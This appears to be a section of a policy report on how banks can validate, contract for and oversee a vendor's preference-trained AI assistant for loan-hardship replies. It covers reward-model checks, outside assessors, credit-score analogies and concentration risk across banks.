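Suppose the vendor's model omits the interest in 83% of replies, and the bank's staff prefer the reply that mentions it 80% of the time. That gives the fuller reply a score 1.39 higher. Ideal training would then produce these results:

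| β in the bank's training | Replies that omit the interest |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% |

The validator can question these raters, read their instructions and ask why the bank chose its value of β. Under SR 26-2, this is part of validating a customised vendor model, and the bank should document, justify and evaluate its adjustments. Bhattacharyya and colleagues would also have the validator review the reasons for the fine-tuning settings.

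The improvement is only reliable for questions like those the staff judged. If a customer asks whether to empty her retirement account, the reply may still depend mostly on the vendor's training. Training hard on a few hundred comparisons can also make the model worse in other ways, and the bank would have to repeat the work for each new version. If the bank only wants to correct the missing interest, it should first try adding a line to the assistant's instructions, which costs almost nothing. Further training makes more sense for judgements that are hard to write down, such as which costs a worried customer most needs to hear about.

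### What a contract could require

Tavasoli and colleagues advise that contracts for cloud services should cover security standards, where data are stored and how the service will continue in an emergency. Such terms protect the bank's data and operations but don't help a validator judge the training. For that, the bank would need to ask for more:

- notice of every model change, with enough time to test the new version;
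- the documentation that the vendor prepares for European firms;
- the results of having lending experts rejudge a sample of the preference data;
- the vendor's reward scores for replies that the bank supplies.

The last request could tell the bank a lot without requiring the vendor to reveal its model's parameters or identify its raters. The bank would write 200 pairs of replies that differ only in whether they mention the interest, and the vendor would report which reply in each pair scored higher. If the reply without the interest scored higher in 150 pairs (75%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points), the bank would have good evidence that the reward model penalises the disclosure, at least in replies like these.

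A vendor would probably not agree, since even a large bank, with $80 billion in assets, may be a small customer of an AI company. Banks may have to negotiate even for notice of changes, since Wan and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 companies had no public protocol for versions and retirements. Banks could bargain together, perhaps through the "nutrition label" that their trade associations proposed.

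A bank's validator may learn more from a confidential file than from a public one, but outside researchers can't check the confidential file for mistakes. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that developers increasingly share information privately, and that this can't replace public transparency.

### Sending in an outside assessor

A vendor that won't open its records to every customer might open them to one trusted assessor. Some developers already hire outsiders to test their models. Wan and colleagues found that five of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, named the risk evaluators they had hired, while Google and Meta did not.

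An assessor can test a model without seeing its training records, though. Companies also earn a point on the index if an independent third party has direct access to their training data, and eight companies, again including Anthropic and OpenAI, did not earn it. A bank therefore shouldn't assume that an outside assessor has examined the preference data.

If the assessor's contract lets the vendor veto a report, the vendor's customers may see only the favourable ones. Banks should also prefer an assessor who can publish without the vendor's approval, with only narrow redactions to protect trade secrets.

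Even a narrow redaction can mislead readers if it removes the most important evidence. A bank that relies on an assessor's report should ask whether the withheld evidence strengthens or weakens the published conclusion. The assessor can usually answer that without revealing the evidence.

General risk tests may not cover loan deferrals, so banks would need an assessor with a different assignment. SR 26-2 allows for outside validators, and banks could share one to save work. If two lending specialists each rejudge 400 of the vendor's comparisons at three minutes per comparison, the job takes 40 hours in total. Fifty banks doing this separately would spend 2,000 hours, and the vendor would have to give 50 sets of outsiders access. With a shared assessor, each bank would still have to decide whether the findings applied to its own product, and all 50 would probably miss anything the assessor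 missed.

### Credit scores that banks can't open

Banks can fairly object that they have long used tools they can't see inside. Lenders rely on consumer credit scores every day, for example, even though the companies that sell them keep the exact formulas secret. It seems inconsistent to accept those scores but reject a reward model because its workings are secret.

A bank can check a vendor's credit score without seeing the formula. Suppose it has 5,000 borrowers in one band of scores and expects 3% of them, or 150, to default. If 154 do, the score is working well enough in that band. If 240 do, the bank can raise its estimate for the band and investigate. It can also collect years of such evidence, because a version of a score may stay in use for a long time. Lenders still use FICO 8, which came out in 2009.

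The same reasoning works for some uses of a preference-trained model, such as flagging fraudulent payments or reading interest rates from loan agreements. The bank can check that output against facts, so it doesn't need to know much about the vendor's raters.

It works less well for the hardship assistant, because the bank has to judge most of its replies by opinion. A randomised trial would help, but it might take a year, during which the vendor could replace the model several times unless it let the bank freeze the version. When outcome data is weaker, the bank has to rely more on the vendor's account of training, and the details of preference training are among the things vendors disclose least.

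### When many banks use the same model

Suppose 40 banks each use a different model, and each model has a 5% chance of a serious fault. On average two banks will have a faulty model, and it is almost impossible that all 40 will. If they all use the same model, the average is still two, but there is a 5% chance that every bank has the fault. If each bank had 20,000 customers who took deferrals without knowing they would owe $210 in interest, the interest would total $168 million across 800,000 customers. The banks might also have to switch off their assistants in the same week, without enough employees to answer the extra calls.

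Shared use also makes a fault easier to find. If each bank's validation has an independent 10% chance of catching it, the chance that at least one of the 40 banks will is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or 98.5%. The chance is lower if the banks all buy the same tests. The others benefit only if they hear about the fault, so a contract should require the vendor to tell all its bank customers when one reports a serious fault.

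No single bank can measure this exposure. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies ask a bank to consider risk in aggregate, including "reliance on common assumptions, data, or methodologies", but only across its own models. The OCC says its November framework for examiners does not imply any requirement to aggregate AI risk, although Morrison Foerster report that a bank's internal reporting may include concentrations. A supervisor could find the overlap between banks fairly easily by asking each one which models and versions it uses, and for which customers.
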